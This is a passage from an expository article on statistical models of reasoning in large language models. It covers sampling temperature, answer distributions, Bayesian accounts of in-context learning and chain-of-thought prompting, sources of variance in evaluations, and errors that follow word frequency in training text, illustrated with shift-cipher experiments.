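# Statistical models of reasoning in large language models and what they say about the sources of errors

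## What a statistical model of reasoning is

A statistical model of reasoning treats a large language model's answer to a question as a random quantity and sets out what the probabilities of the different answers depend on. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Given the same arithmetic problem ten times, it may answer correctly seven times and produce two different wrong answers in the other three. Researchers build statistical models to explain why the correct answer comes up that often, where the wrong ones come from, and how the proportions would change if someone worded the question differently. The word "model" therefore refers both to the network that produces the text and to a researcher's simplified description, in equations, of how that network behaves.

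### Next-token sampling and temperature

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far (the prompt), the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text until the passage is complete. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, likewise describe prompting as drawing an output from a probability distribution that the prompt selects. The main phase of training, called pretraining, adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens that came next in the training text as probable as possible. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Answers vary because the tokens are drawn at random,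 and one different token early on can change the rest of the text.

Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. If s(i) is the score of token i, then

p(token i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ over all tokens j of exp(s(j) / T)

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of about 67% at T = 1. Halving the temperature raises that to 87%, and doubling it lowers it to 51%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100% and the output becomes deterministic, provided nothing else in the system adds randomness. At very high temperatures, the scores hardly matter and the text degenerates.

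Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects correctness. They gave four fairly small models questions in programming, mathematics and theory of mind, and typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, either the model was always right at temperature zero and its success rate fell as the temperature rose, or it was always wrong at zero and its success rate rose to a single peak before falling. Many questions of the second kind were easy and peaked just above zero, where a little randomness was enough for the model to avoid its wrong deterministic answer. The answer at temperature zero comes from taking the most likely token at every step, and it may differ from the answer the model gives most often when sampling.

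### In-context examples and chains of thought

A prompt can contain worked examples, called in-context examples, from which the model learns a task without any change to its weights. Hu and colleagues give the prompt "grass is green, apple is red, sky is", to which the model should reply "blue", although the prompt contains no instruction to name a colour.

Some tasks are hard for a model to infer from questions and answers alone. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer, and a prompt can elicit one by including such steps in its examples. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the task of doubling a country's telephone code. When the prompt's two examples included the intermediate step, GPT-3.5 replied that Japan has the code 81, so the answer is 162. It failed when the same examples gave only the final answers. This is a single hand-picked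 case with an old model, but it shows how the steps the model has written become part of the text from which it predicts the next token.

Reasoning models no longer depend on such examples. They are language models trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that meet some standard, such as a correct final answer. Each chain is one of many that the same model could have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a researcher who reads only one chain therefore cannot properly judge what caused the answer.

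### The answer distribution

The answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which a language model gives each possible final answer to one fixed prompt. Many chains of thought can lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over chains:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ over chains of p(answer | chain, prompt) × p(chain | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". Each chain contributes the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability that the model then gives the answer.

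Suppose a user asks a model what 12 pens cost at three for £2, and the model always writes one of two chains of reasoning. The numbers are invented.

| Chain of thought | p(chain) | p(£8) after it | p(£18) after it | p(£6) after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of three pens, at £2 a group | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Six pairs of pens, at £3 a pair | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

The correct answer, £8, has probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695. The answer £18 has probability 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27, and £6 has the remaining 0.035. So £8 is the modal (most probable) answer. Two independent attempts agree with probability 0.695² + 0.27² + 0.035², or about 0.56. Most errors are £18, which comes from choosing the second chain, where the two numbers in the price are swapped. The £6 errors come from a slip at the end of a sound chain.

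The sum is different from the probability of each answer when the model replies without a chain. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) use separate symbols for the two quantities. For example, a model could answer £8 in 70% of its attempts with a chain and in 40% without one.

A real language model has far too many possible chains to sum over, so researchers estimate the distribution by repeating the prompt and counting answers. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that majority voting, which returns the most frequent of several sampled answers, relies on the same estimate. The counts approach the true probabilities slowly. After a hundred attempts at the pen question, the estimated probability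 of £8 would still have a standard error of nearly five percentage points. The paper also stresses that temperature changes the distribution itself, besides adding noise to each attempt. An answer distribution therefore depends on the language model, the prompt and the temperature.

### Latent variables and Bayes' rule

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes but that a researcher assumes to have shaped the data. Suppose a letter from a stranger proposes a meeting on "3/4". Whether that means 3 April or March 4 depends on a latent variable, the writer's nationality. Say that 60% of such letters come from British writers and 40% from Americans. The letter also contains the spelling "colour", which 95% of the British writers would use and 5% of the Americans. Bayes' rule combines the starting probabilities, called the prior, with the evidence:

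p(hidden value | evidence) = p(evidence | hidden value) × p(hidden value) / p(evidence)

For a British writer this gives 0.95 × 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), or about 0.97. The resulting probabilities are called the posterior. The reader should now give 3 April a probability of about 97%. The spelling of the word affects this probability only through what it indicates about the writer's nationality.

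Statistical models of reasoning can treat both the task and the chain of thought as latent variables. A prompt such as "Grass is green, apple is red" makes some tasks more likely than others, and in the Bayesian account of prompting, the language model answers as if it had a posterior over tasks. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treats the chain of thought as a latent variable between question and answer. Even when the chain is visible, the answer distribution averages over all the chains the model might have written. Bayes' rule also gives the probability of a chain given the answer. If the model answers £8 to the pen question, the probability that it wrote the sound chain is 0.665 / 0.695, or about 96%.

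### Outputs, training data and internal computation

The claim that a language model "is Bayesian", or that it follows some other statistical model, can mean that the statistical model's equations fit the language model's outputs, that they describe its training data, or that the network carries out the calculation internally. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Fitting a statistical model to outputs assumes the least about the network. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), researchers gave language models quantities to estimate and fitted several equations to the replies. One equation makes each estimate a weighted average of the input and a fixed prior belief. Another is a Kalman filter, a standard rule for revising an estimate after every new observation. The researchers also looked at how the replies changed when they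 altered the conditions, rather than relying on a good fit in any single condition. That caution is sound, because different processes can produce the same outputs. In the pen question, for example, a language model that always wrote the same chain and then gave £8, £18 and £6 with probabilities 0.695, 0.27 and 0.035 would have exactly the answer distribution calculated above, without choosing between chains.

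Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, apply a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. A description of a system can cover the problem it solves and the ideal solution, or the procedure it uses to approximate that solution. If a network's behaviour agrees with Bayes' rule, this may show only that the rule is the ideal solution and that the network approximates it well by another procedure. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, add that a Bayesian model can be useful even when the approximation is rough, because departures from the ideal show where another explanation is needed.

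Some statistical models make assumptions about the training data rather than the network. Hu and colleagues assume that every training document has its own hidden task, drawn from a prior over tasks, and that the examples in the document are independent of one another once the task is fixed. They prove that a language model trained on such documents and prompted with examples approximates a Bayesian estimate. In reply to evidence that GPT-3.5 violates a requirement of Bayesian prediction, they point out that the training data of commercial models may not satisfy their assumption. The theorem can then still be true, but it alone doesn't assure us that GPT-3.5 or any other commercial model approximates a Bayesian estimate.

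Researchers have to look inside a network to support claims about its internal computation. So far they have mostly done this with small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all large language models) trained on artificial data for which the correct posterior can be calculated. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) showed that a linear projection of the network's internal activity reproduced the pattern of correct probabilities over the hidden states of the process that generated the data. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) comes closer to identifying a cause. The outputs of its small transformers matched exact posteriors to within a fraction of a bit, and when the researchers disabled the attention heads (components that carry information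 between positions in the text) one at a time, a single head in the first layer proved uniquely important.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) shows how a model's outputs and internals can differ. Researchers trained transformers on variables that share a hidden cause and looked for a quantity inside the network that behaves like a belief about that cause. The correct belief took five different values, but the internal quantity, measured just after the attention step, took only three: positive, negative, or zero when the two pieces of evidence disagreed. It therefore reflected the direction of the evidence but not the amount. None of these experiments examined a commercial reasoning model, so they show what a transformer can learn to compute without establishing what the large models do.

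### Three sources of variation

The data for testing any of these claims are answers, which vary for three reasons. Repeating the same prompt gives new draws from one answer distribution. Changing the wording can change the distribution. For example, if the wording "three pens cost £2" raised the probability of the sound chain from 0.7 to 0.9, the probability of £8 would rise from 0.695 to 0.865. A different question may also be harder. The term "answer consistency" can therefore refer to agreement between repeats or between equivalent wordings, and a language model may do well on one and badly on the other.

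The law of total variance separates these sources. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of such scores into a part between questions, which differ in difficulty, and a part within questions, where attempts differ. If questions have several wordings, the within-question part divides again by wording. In another invented example, a test has two questions, each in two wordings. The success probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85 for the first question's wordings and 0.70 and 0.30 for the second's. The overall success rate is 0.70 and the total variance is 0.21, which breaks down as follows.

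| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | 0.040 | 19% |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.021 | 10% |
| Repeated sampling | 0.149 | 71% |

A researcher who ran each wording only once would see only the sum of the last two rows, and might attribute 81% of the variance to wording when the true share is 10%. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes of wording which preserve the meaning account for up to half of the variance in a model's correctness. It used single runs, and describes its figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The bound is probably closer to the true effect for Claude Opus 4.5, which was run at temperature zero, than for models that sampled freely. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) repeated each prompt many times and traced between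 10% and 34% of the variance in output to sampling alone. Its tasks were creative, so the share for mathematics could be quite different.

Two tests with the same average score can differ in where their variance comes from. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, compares two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, results were fairly consistent for any one question and varied more between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, more of the variation came from inconsistent results on the same question.

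Averaging reduces a given kind of variation only if the researcher averages over its source. More attempts per question reduce the variation from sampling but not the variation from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The standard deviation from the choice of questions is 5, so the difference is little evidence that one model is better. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) specifies that when researchers average over wordings, the variants must keep the task, content and answer format the same, because otherwise they amount to different questions.

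### Four views of where errors come from

On the Bayesian view, a language model infers a hidden task from the prompt, and it errs when the prompt leaves the task uncertain or when training has given it a poor approximation of the distribution it was meant to learn. The text-frequency view attributes errors to the training objective, which favours common sequences of words even when the correct answer is rare. A third group of statistical models attributes errors to the chain of thought, where each step may go wrong and the risk of error accumulates as the chain gets longer. The fourth view takes the language model's distribution over answers as given and attributes errors to the probability it assigns to wrong answers. Further attempts at the same question reveal this probability but do not reduce it.

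## Errors from uncertainty about the task

On the Bayesian view, the training text is a mixture of documents from many hidden tasks, such as writing a short biography. To continue a document well, a network has to infer the document's task from its opening. A prompt serves as another such opening, giving the network evidence about which task the user means.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that lists "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", followed by "USA → ?". Both pairs fit the task of naming a country's capital and the task of naming its largest city, so Washington and New York are both reasonable answers. If the pairs were "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul", only the largest-city task would fit.

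A Bayesian predictor doesn't have to choose one task. It averages the answers that the different tasks would give, weighting each task by its posterior:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ over tasks of p(answer | question, task) × p(task | prompt)

Suppose a user wants a language model to label film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the acting. Most people who want such labels care about the film as a whole, so the model starts with a prior of 0.1 on the acting task and 0.9 on the film task. In each of the user's examples, the reviewer disliked the acting but liked much else, and the label is "negative". That label has a probability of 0.9 under the acting task and 0.3 under the film task, so each example triples the odds on the acting task, which start at 1 to 9. The posterior probability of the acting task is 0.10 with no examples, 0.25 after one, 0.50 after two, 0.75 after three and 0.90 after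 four.

For a new review of the same kind, the probability of the label "negative" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 with no examples, and 0.84 after four. No number of examples can raise it above 0.9, because labels vary a little even when the task is certain. (These numbers are invented.)

### A mixture of hidden Markov models

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave this idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their model, each task, which they call a concept, sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves through unobserved states. Each state depends only on the one before it and produces one token. In short biographies, for example, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie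 was", relies on the step from name to nationality. GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

No real biography reads like this prompt. After "German" a biography would go on to "physicist", whereas the prompt jumps to another person's name. The prompt is thus very improbable under every task in the training text, including the right one. The right task can still win if the prompt is even more improbable under the others. Leaving the priors aside, Xie and colleagues write the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one as

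exp(n × r), where r = (1/n) × log [p(prompt | wrong task) / p(prompt | right task)]

and n is the number of examples. If r settles at a negative value, the weight of the wrong task shrinks to zero as n grows. In the film-review case r is −log 3, or about −1.1, and the weight falls by a factor of three with each example.

The jumps between examples could spoil this, because they might happen to look less odd under a wrong task than under the right one. Xie and colleagues therefore require that, for every wrong task,

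Σ over token positions j = 1 to k of KL_j(right task ‖ wrong task) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here k is the number of tokens in an example. KL is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. KL_j is the average evidence that the token at position j gives for the right task over the wrong one. The two terms on the right are upper limits on the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. Longer examples increase only the left side, so they make the condition easier to meet.

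If the condition holds, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the correct one as the number of examples goes to infinity, and its error rate becomes the lowest achievable. If the condition fails for some wrong task, the extra error is limited because tasks that are hard to tell from the right one also tend to give similar answers. The bound on this extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. The proof assumes that the language model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the user's task was part of the mixture.

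To test the idea with real networks, the researchers built GINC, a small artificial dataset of 1,000 training documents (about 10 million tokens) from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

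The more informative tests changed the training text. When all the training documents came from a single task, adding more examples to the prompt brought no improvement. Training on random sequences that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens didn't produce in-context learning either. These two results are good evidence that the mixture of tasks matters, not just the variety of the text. In a third test, the transformer failed on prompts from five tasks that were absent from training.

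That last failure shows a limit of the Bayesian view. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish "skill recognition", where a model selects a task it has already seen in training, from "skill learning", where it picks up a new rule from the prompt. They place the Bayesian account under skill recognition. In one experiment they review, by Raventós and colleagues, transformers trained on a small set of linear functions behaved like an ideal Bayesian choosing among those functions. Transformers trained on a larger set behaved like ordinary least squares, which can fit linear functions outside the set. Mao, Liu and colleagues also point out that studies of skill recognition have relied on synthetic data or pure theory, and that researchers variously define the hidden variable as the transition probabilities of a hidden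 Markov model, a topic, or a pattern of activity inside the network.

Experiments on GINC also showed that networks that predict text almost equally well can differ greatly in their accuracy on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, a 12-layer transformer answered 81% of prompts correctly and an LSTM 96%, although the LSTM was slightly worse at predicting held-out text from the training distribution. One likely reason is that prompts are rare sequences under that distribution, so a network can predict ordinary documents well and still do badly on prompts.

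### Prompting error and pretraining error

Hu and colleagues extend the Bayesian account to examples that contain reasoning, and they drop the assumption of perfect training. Their statistical model generates a prompt by first drawing a task θ from a prior π. For each of n examples, it then draws a question z₀ and steps z₁ to z_H, where z_H is the final answer. Each step depends on the task, all earlier steps in the same example and fresh random noise. The prompt ends with a new question, and the language model writes its own steps until it reaches an answer. Setting H = 1 removes the intermediate steps and gives direct answering.

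With unlimited training documents of this kind and a large enough network, the probability of each final answer would be

p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | new question, θ) × π(θ | prompt) dθ

This is the same average over tasks as before, with an integral in place of the sum. Like any answer distribution, it already averages over the language model's own chains. The steps in the examples still matter because they are part of the evidence that affects the posterior π(θ | prompt).

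The total error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two answer distributions, that of someone who knows the task and that of the actual language model. Hu and colleagues prove that it is at most the sum of two parts:

- The prompting error compares someone who knows the task with a perfectly trained model that has to infer it from the prompt.
- The pretraining error compares the perfectly trained model with the actual one on the same prompt.

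In the film review example, someone who knew the task would give the label "negative" a probability of 0.9, and an ideal Bayesian with four examples would give it 0.84. This difference is prompting error. If a real model gave the label only 0.70, the further drop from 0.84 would be pretraining error. More examples would eliminate the prompting error but generally not the pretraining error.

The prompting error has two sources. Inferring the task from a limited number of examples is difficult, and the examples may not match the question, as when a user shows the model arithmetic problems and then asks about philosophy.

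Without such a mismatch, and with a finite set of possible tasks, the prompting error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than a constant times

H × b × (number of wrong tasks) × e^(−λn) / (δ × √π(θ))

The quantity b is the largest gap in log probability between the actual and the perfect model on any one step. The rate λ is a lower bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the right task's distribution over whole examples and that of any wrong task. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The exponential arises because the examples are independent once the task is fixed. Each example multiplies the likelihood of a wrong task, relative to the right one, by a factor whose square root is on average at most 1 − λ. After n examples, the square root of the relative likelihood is therefore on average at most (1 − λ)^n, which is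 at most e^(−λn).

The bound depends on the square root of the prior, so it is ten times larger for a task that is a hundred times rarer in training. Offsetting this takes log(10)/λ extra examples, or about 23 when λ = 0.1. Two tasks count as the same if they always lead to the same final answers, so a model doesn't need to work out which of several valid methods the examples use.

The experiments fit the bound's general shape. Hu and colleagues trained small transformers to infer an unknown function, either a two-layer neural network or a decision tree, from examples. The error fell exponentially as examples were added, up to about 20 examples for the neural networks and 65 for the decision trees. It then levelled off, and the researchers attribute the remainder to pretraining error. However, they trained the transformers on data from the same model that the theorem assumes, and they leave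 for future work how the error depends on λ, the depth of the network, or the amount of training data.

The split between prompting error and pretraining error also shows how much the Bayesian view leaves unexplained. When someone asks for the price of 12 pens, the task is almost certain, so the prompting error is close to zero. Nearly every mistake on such a question would count as pretraining error. The theory bounds the size of that error but doesn't predict which wrong answers a model will give.

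### When intermediate steps help

Examples that include intermediate steps contain more evidence about the task than examples with only answers. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly trained model, this extra evidence makes chain-of-thought prompting at least as good as direct answering on average over all tasks and prompts. It can still be worse for a particular task.

One illustration is an arithmetic task in which city names stand for longitudes, so that Paris + Beijing = 118. GPT-4 was given ten examples before each of 200 test equations. It got 59.5% right when the examples gave only answers and 81.5% when they included the full calculation. When the examples contained true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations, accuracy fell to 2.5%. With other partial chains of reasoning in the examples, accuracy was between 66% and 80%.

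Hu and colleagues explain cases where a chain does worse by saying that its steps carry little useful information. That would explain a lack of improvement, but hardly a drop from 59.5% to 2.5%. The prompt with population facts still contained ten worked answers, which should have been as informative about the task as before. The facts might have suggested a different task, such as adding up populations, but the ten answers contradict that. It seems more likely that the unusual format led GPT-4 into text it handled badly, which would be pretraining error.

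Steps in the answer can also help when the task is perfectly clear. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace this to the local structure of training text, in which things that appear together tend to be closely related. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of Paris. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use two connections it has often seen. If A is the country, B the capital and C the climate, and if A is irrelevant to C once B is known, then

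p(C | A) = Σ over B of p(C | B) × p(B | A)

The proof that reasoning through intermediate variables reduces bias covers a simple case, a row of variables in which each depends on the one before and training shows only neighbouring pairs. The training objective also rewards a predictor for spreading its probabilities evenly. Under this objective, the best direct prediction for two variables that never appeared together is a uniform guess, and for neighbours it is a mixture of the true probability and a uniform guess. Chaining the predictions for neighbours gives an estimate that puts some weight w on the true probability, and its squared bias is (1 − w)² times that of the direct guess. If w = 0.6, 16% of the squared bias would remain.

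Prystawski and colleagues then trained transformers on samples from artificial networks of 100 linked yes-or-no variables. Each sample showed only some of the variables, and the researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from appearing together. The transformers made better predictions for these pairs when they wrote out intermediate variables first, but only if the training samples had shown variables close together in the network. They did about as well when they chose their own intermediate variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Training on local samples and then reasoning through intermediate variables also required much less data than training on all the variables at once. The researchers had selected networks with strong dependencies, because otherwise a direct guess from overall frequencies would have been nearly correct.

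The trained networks' direct guesses for unseen pairs were closer to these overall frequencies than to a uniform distribution. For the question about France, this would mean guessing the most common climate in the training text. This kind of error has little to do with uncertainty about the task. The model may correctly identify the question as one about climate, and more examples of similar questions would not supply the missing connection between France and its climate.

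Intermediate steps help only if the model can carry them out. Tong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six-digit addition and then gave it seven-digit problems. Accuracy improved substantially when the chain broke a problem into six-digit addition and other operations the model had mastered. When the steps still required seven-digit addition, the model did worse than with no chain, and more examples lowered its accuracy further. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from familiarity with the format, because the researchers had also trained the model on 500,000 worked solutions that used the successful method.

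In the analysis by Hu and colleagues, examples with more steps give more evidence about the task, but the theorem's guarantee of a given accuracy then assumes a deeper network and more training documents. The depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of documents grows as a power of the number of steps. These are sufficient conditions, so smaller networks might do just as well.

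### How wording affects the posterior

Rewording the instruction can change the prior without changing the task. In the film-review case, suppose the user keeps the same examples but rewrites the instruction to mention performances, and this raises the prior on the acting task from 0.10 to 0.25.

| Number of examples | Posterior, original wording | Posterior, new wording | Gap in percentage points |
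|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.8 |

The gap widens at first, since a small amount of evidence has the greatest effect when the two tasks are about equally likely. Later it shrinks by nearly a factor of three with each example. In this case, the new wording has exactly the same effect as one more example, because each triples the odds on the acting task.

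Tong and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With N examples and any two instructions, the difference between the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian gives to an answer is, with high probability and for large enough N, at most

2β × exp(−αN)

where α and β are positive constants. They assume a finite set of tasks, all with a prior above zero, and a limit on how sharply the probability of an instruction can change with its wording. They also make an identifiability assumption, under which any two different tasks must produce different distributions of examples. The tasks of naming capitals and largest cities satisfy it, because they differ for Australia and Turkey. A given prompt may still contain only countries where they agree, and if most countries were like that, α would be small and a user would need many examples.

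The theorem covers wrong instructions as long as they are wrong in a consistent way. If the instruction is to subtract but the examples show addition, enough examples will outweigh the instruction. But if every example comes with a different wrong instruction, the bound contains a term that does not shrink as N grows. The theorem then no longer guarantees convergence, but this does not prove that the effect of wording persists.

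Tong and colleagues looked for the effect in Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, by giving it between 1 and 50 examples of three-digit addition. They measured how sensitive its output scores were to small changes in the internal representation of the operator symbol. When the examples used the correct plus sign, sensitivity stayed close to zero. When they all used a multiplication sign, it started high and gradually declined as examples were added. When each example used a random wrong operator, it increased. All three patterns agree with the theory, but the experiment covered only one very simple task and measured sensitivity rather than accuracy.

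They also tested whether examples that rule out other tasks help more. In one test, the task was to name the sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B got 20% right with eight examples that could fit several rules, and 60% with eight that pointed clearly to one. In a similar test with companies and people, the clearer examples raised its accuracy from 65% to 85%.

For a real language model, the bound has a second term, which depends on how far the model departs from the ideal Bayesian and does not shrink at the rate α. If two wordings still lead to different answers after dozens of clear examples, then on the Bayesian view the difference must come from pretraining error.

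### Task descriptions as priors

Most prompts today describe a task and contain few examples or none, so a theorem about large numbers of examples does not cover them. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat the description itself as a prior over tasks. It has two properties. Its specificity is how narrowly it pins down the task if it applies, and its reliability p is the probability that it applies at all. The prior is then

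p × (prior given by the description) + (1 − p) × (prior without any description)

The value of a task description can be measured in examples. A description is worth ten examples if a predictor without it needs ten more examples to reach the same expected error.

They work this out for linear regression, where the task is a set of d unknown coefficients. The specificity c is one divided by the variance that the description leaves in each coefficient. If little is known beforehand, a fully reliable description is worth about c + d + 1 examples. With five coefficients and c = 100, that comes to 106 examples, and the description is still worth 103 after the predictor has received 100 examples.

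A small risk that the description is wrong greatly reduces its value. With p = 0.9, the same description is worth only 4.7 examples if the prompt contains no others. Making it more specific hardly helps, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies, and the ideal predictor has to allow for the chance that it doesn't. Examples can confirm the description, and after 100 of them its value rises to 83.5 examples.

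Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models. Each prompt listed a few numbers and asked for the next one, and a description stated the distribution from which the numbers' true average came. The ideal prediction is

(c × m + n × ȳ) / (c + n)

where m is the average given by the description, ȳ is the average of the n numbers shown, and c is how many numbers the description is worth. For c = 36, none of the five models tested without reasoning got even a third of the value that the ideal predictor got from the description. With reasoning enabled, four out of six models, among them GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, came very close to the ideal predictor's error.

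When the researchers gave the same descriptions but stated a lower precision, three of the models relied on them less, by about as much as they should. In another test, the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 again matched the ideal, which requires relying less on a description when the numbers contradict it. Without reasoning, they did little better than a predictor that gives the description a fixed weight.

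These results show that current reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies all the quantities. They are weaker evidence that language models infer tasks in a Bayesian way, because a model with a chain of thought can treat the prompt as a statistics exercise and calculate the weighted average. The implicit inference that Xie and colleagues describe should work without a written calculation, but the models fell short without one. Ordinary instructions also don't come with a stated precision or reliability.

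### Testable predictions

Under the Bayesian view, the order of the examples should not matter if they are independent given the task, because the posterior then depends on the product of their likelihoods, which is the same in any order. Researchers have tested this prediction and the related martingale property, that a Bayesian predictor's expected future prediction equals its current one.

The prediction that order doesn't matter holds strictly only for models with independent examples, such as the main model of Hu and colleagues. They also describe a more general version in which later examples depend on earlier ones, as when a writer lists cats and dogs before panthers and meerkats. An ideal Bayesian could respond to order in that version, and also in the hidden Markov model of Xie and colleagues, where the hidden state carries over from one example to the next. Still, the effect in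 Xie and colleagues' experiment was large, with reordering the same four examples changing accuracy on GINC by 10 to 40 percentage points. They ran this test on their smallest transformer, which had also learned the training text least well, so much of the effect could come from pretraining error.

The second prediction is that errors shrink as examples are added, quickly at first and then down to a floor set by pretraining. It applies to average error, because a single unrepresentative example can push the posterior towards the wrong task. GINC also contains an exception to this prediction. In a version with 12 tasks and more predictable text, accuracy was higher with no examples than with a few, and it recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural format caused the initial drop. The prediction is less simple for differences between wordings, which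 can grow over the first one or two examples before they shrink. A test of the theory therefore needs prompts with enough examples to get past that stage.

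## Errors that follow the frequency of text in the training data

The text-frequency view predicts which wrong answer a model will give when the task is clear, which the Bayesian view doesn't. A network trained to predict ordinary text should do better when the task, the question or the correct answer is common in text, and its wrong answers should tend to be more common in text than the right ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this pattern even for tasks that anyone could complete by following a simple rule.

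### Why probability matters when only one answer is right

The main example is the shift cipher, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle solutions and plot details. Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so how common the decoded words are shouldn't affect a model's accuracy.

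McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why it might matter anyway:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, p(output), is how probable the output is as a piece of text. The factor p(input | output) measures how well the output accounts for the coded message. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, this factor is zero for every wrong output, so the prior has no influence. A network that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some wrong outputs a value above zero, so the prior can affect which output it produces.

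Suppose a message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The network's knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1, but ordinary text favours "own" by 5,000 to 1. Together they favour "own" by 50 to 1. If the network knew the cipher a thousand times better, "owl" would win by 20 to 1. (The odds are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own" to this message.)

This is the same rule as in the Bayesian account of prompting, but here the prior is over answers rather than tasks. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network calculates the two factors separately.

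McCoy and colleagues expected rare inputs to have a weaker effect than rare outputs. A network has trained less on rare inputs, but that should matter only if it relies on memorized inputs instead of applying a rule.

### Cipher results for GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks at temperature zero, mostly without a chain of thought. One task was to decode sentences from news articles written in a shift cipher, with 100 sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt always stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at shift 1, 76% at shift 3 and at least half at shift 13, but less than 3% at each of the other 22 shifts. Shifts 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. However, GPT-4 did worse at shift 13 than at shifts 1 and 3, even though 13 is by far the most common of the three. GPT-4's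 training data may have differed from C4, or small shifts may be easier.

The researchers varied the probability of the output by replacing words in the news sentences with unlikely but grammatical ones, then shuffling the words of the new sentences to make a third, even less probable set. GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 was 51% for the original sentences and 13% for the shuffled ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy dropped from 97% to 53%.

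The wrong answers are more specific evidence for the theory. When the researchers replaced one word in a sentence with an implausible word of similar spelling, both models gave the usual word more often than the implausible one, which was correct. At shift 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, some of its answers were famous quotations, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This pattern follows from Bayes' rule, because the prior has more influence when the model has less information about the cipher.

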